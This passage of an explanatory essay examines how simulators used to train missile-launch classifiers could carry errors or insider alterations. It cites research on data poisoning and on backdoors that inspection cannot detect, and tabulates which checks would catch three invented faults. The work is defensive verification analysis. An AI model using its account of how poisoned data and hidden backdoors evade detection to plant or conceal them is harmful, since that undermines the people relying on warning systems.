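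If a simulator makes every launch too bright, all the synthetic launches are poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that the spectral method assumes a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, but here there are no clean ones. If live launches were added as 5% of the data and looked different from the synthetic ones, clustering could flag the live launches as the suspicious minority.

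Better detection software may not expose a corrupted simulator. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature without some knowledge of how the data should look. For missile plumes, that knowledge has to come from physics or live measurements. Inspecting the finished classifier also has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor so well that the result looks exactly like one without a backdoor. However, the attacker in that paper controls the training, and someone who only alters a simulator does not.

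### Three invented faults

The table applies these checks to three faults:

- **Brightness bias:** before accreditation, a developer enters a wrong sensor constant that makes every plume 20% too bright.
- **Wrong threat representation:** analysts give a foreign missile the wrong propellant.
- **Rare alteration:** after accreditation, an insider changes the simulator's program file so that plumes are too dim in 1% of conditions.

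| Check | Brightness bias | Wrong threat representation | Rare alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Yes, if the test includes the sensor | No | Only if a test problem meets the conditions |
| Conservation laws | No | No | Possibly, if applied to every launch |
| Rerun with a clean copy | No | No | Yes, if it includes affected launches |
| Independent simulator | Yes, unless it shares the constant | Only with a separate threat representation | Yes, if it includes affected launches |
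| Signatures | No | No | Yes |
| Classifiers trained on two simulators | Yes, unless both share the constant | Only with separate threat representations | Rarely |
| Live launches | Yes, with enough of them | Only if that missile has flown | Rarely |
| Poisoning detection | No | No | Possibly |

Whether these checks would expose the rare alteration depends on when the insider made it. If that was before accreditation, the signature would be valid and the "clean" copy would contain the same fault. The best hope would then be to compare results with an independent simulator and carefully review the source code.

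A wrong threat representation is the hardest error to catch because the simulator's calculations are correct for the missile described, but the description is wrong. A second team of analysts could write its own description from the same intelligence. If the teams chose different propellants, developers would at least learn that the evidence did not settle the question, but both teams could also choose the same wrong propellant.

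### Partial checks for an attack that has never happened

No live data exist for a large intercontinental attack because nobody has launched one or could safely stage one. A realistic rehearsal would use up hundreds of long-range missiles, and other countries might mistake it for a real attack.

Testers can still check parts of the problem. They could combine recordings of separate real launches into one scene to see whether the classifier works with hundreds of plumes at once. Regional attacks, such as Iran's on Israel, provide real crowded scenes, though with different missiles and shorter flights.

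The United States could also test how well its analysts describe foreign missiles by having them describe an American one. Analysts who did not know the design would write a threat representation using only the kind of observations they normally get of a foreign test. Engineers could then compare that representation with the true design, and compare a launch simulated from it with live data. This would measure typical errors in the process, but not the error for any particular foreign missile.

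Finally, developers can simulate the attack with every propellant, trajectory and launch pattern that analysts consider plausible, and report the classifier's worst miss rate alongside its average. If it missed 2% of launches with the propellant analysts think most likely but 30% with another plausible one, commanders would know how much its performance depended on the intelligence being right.
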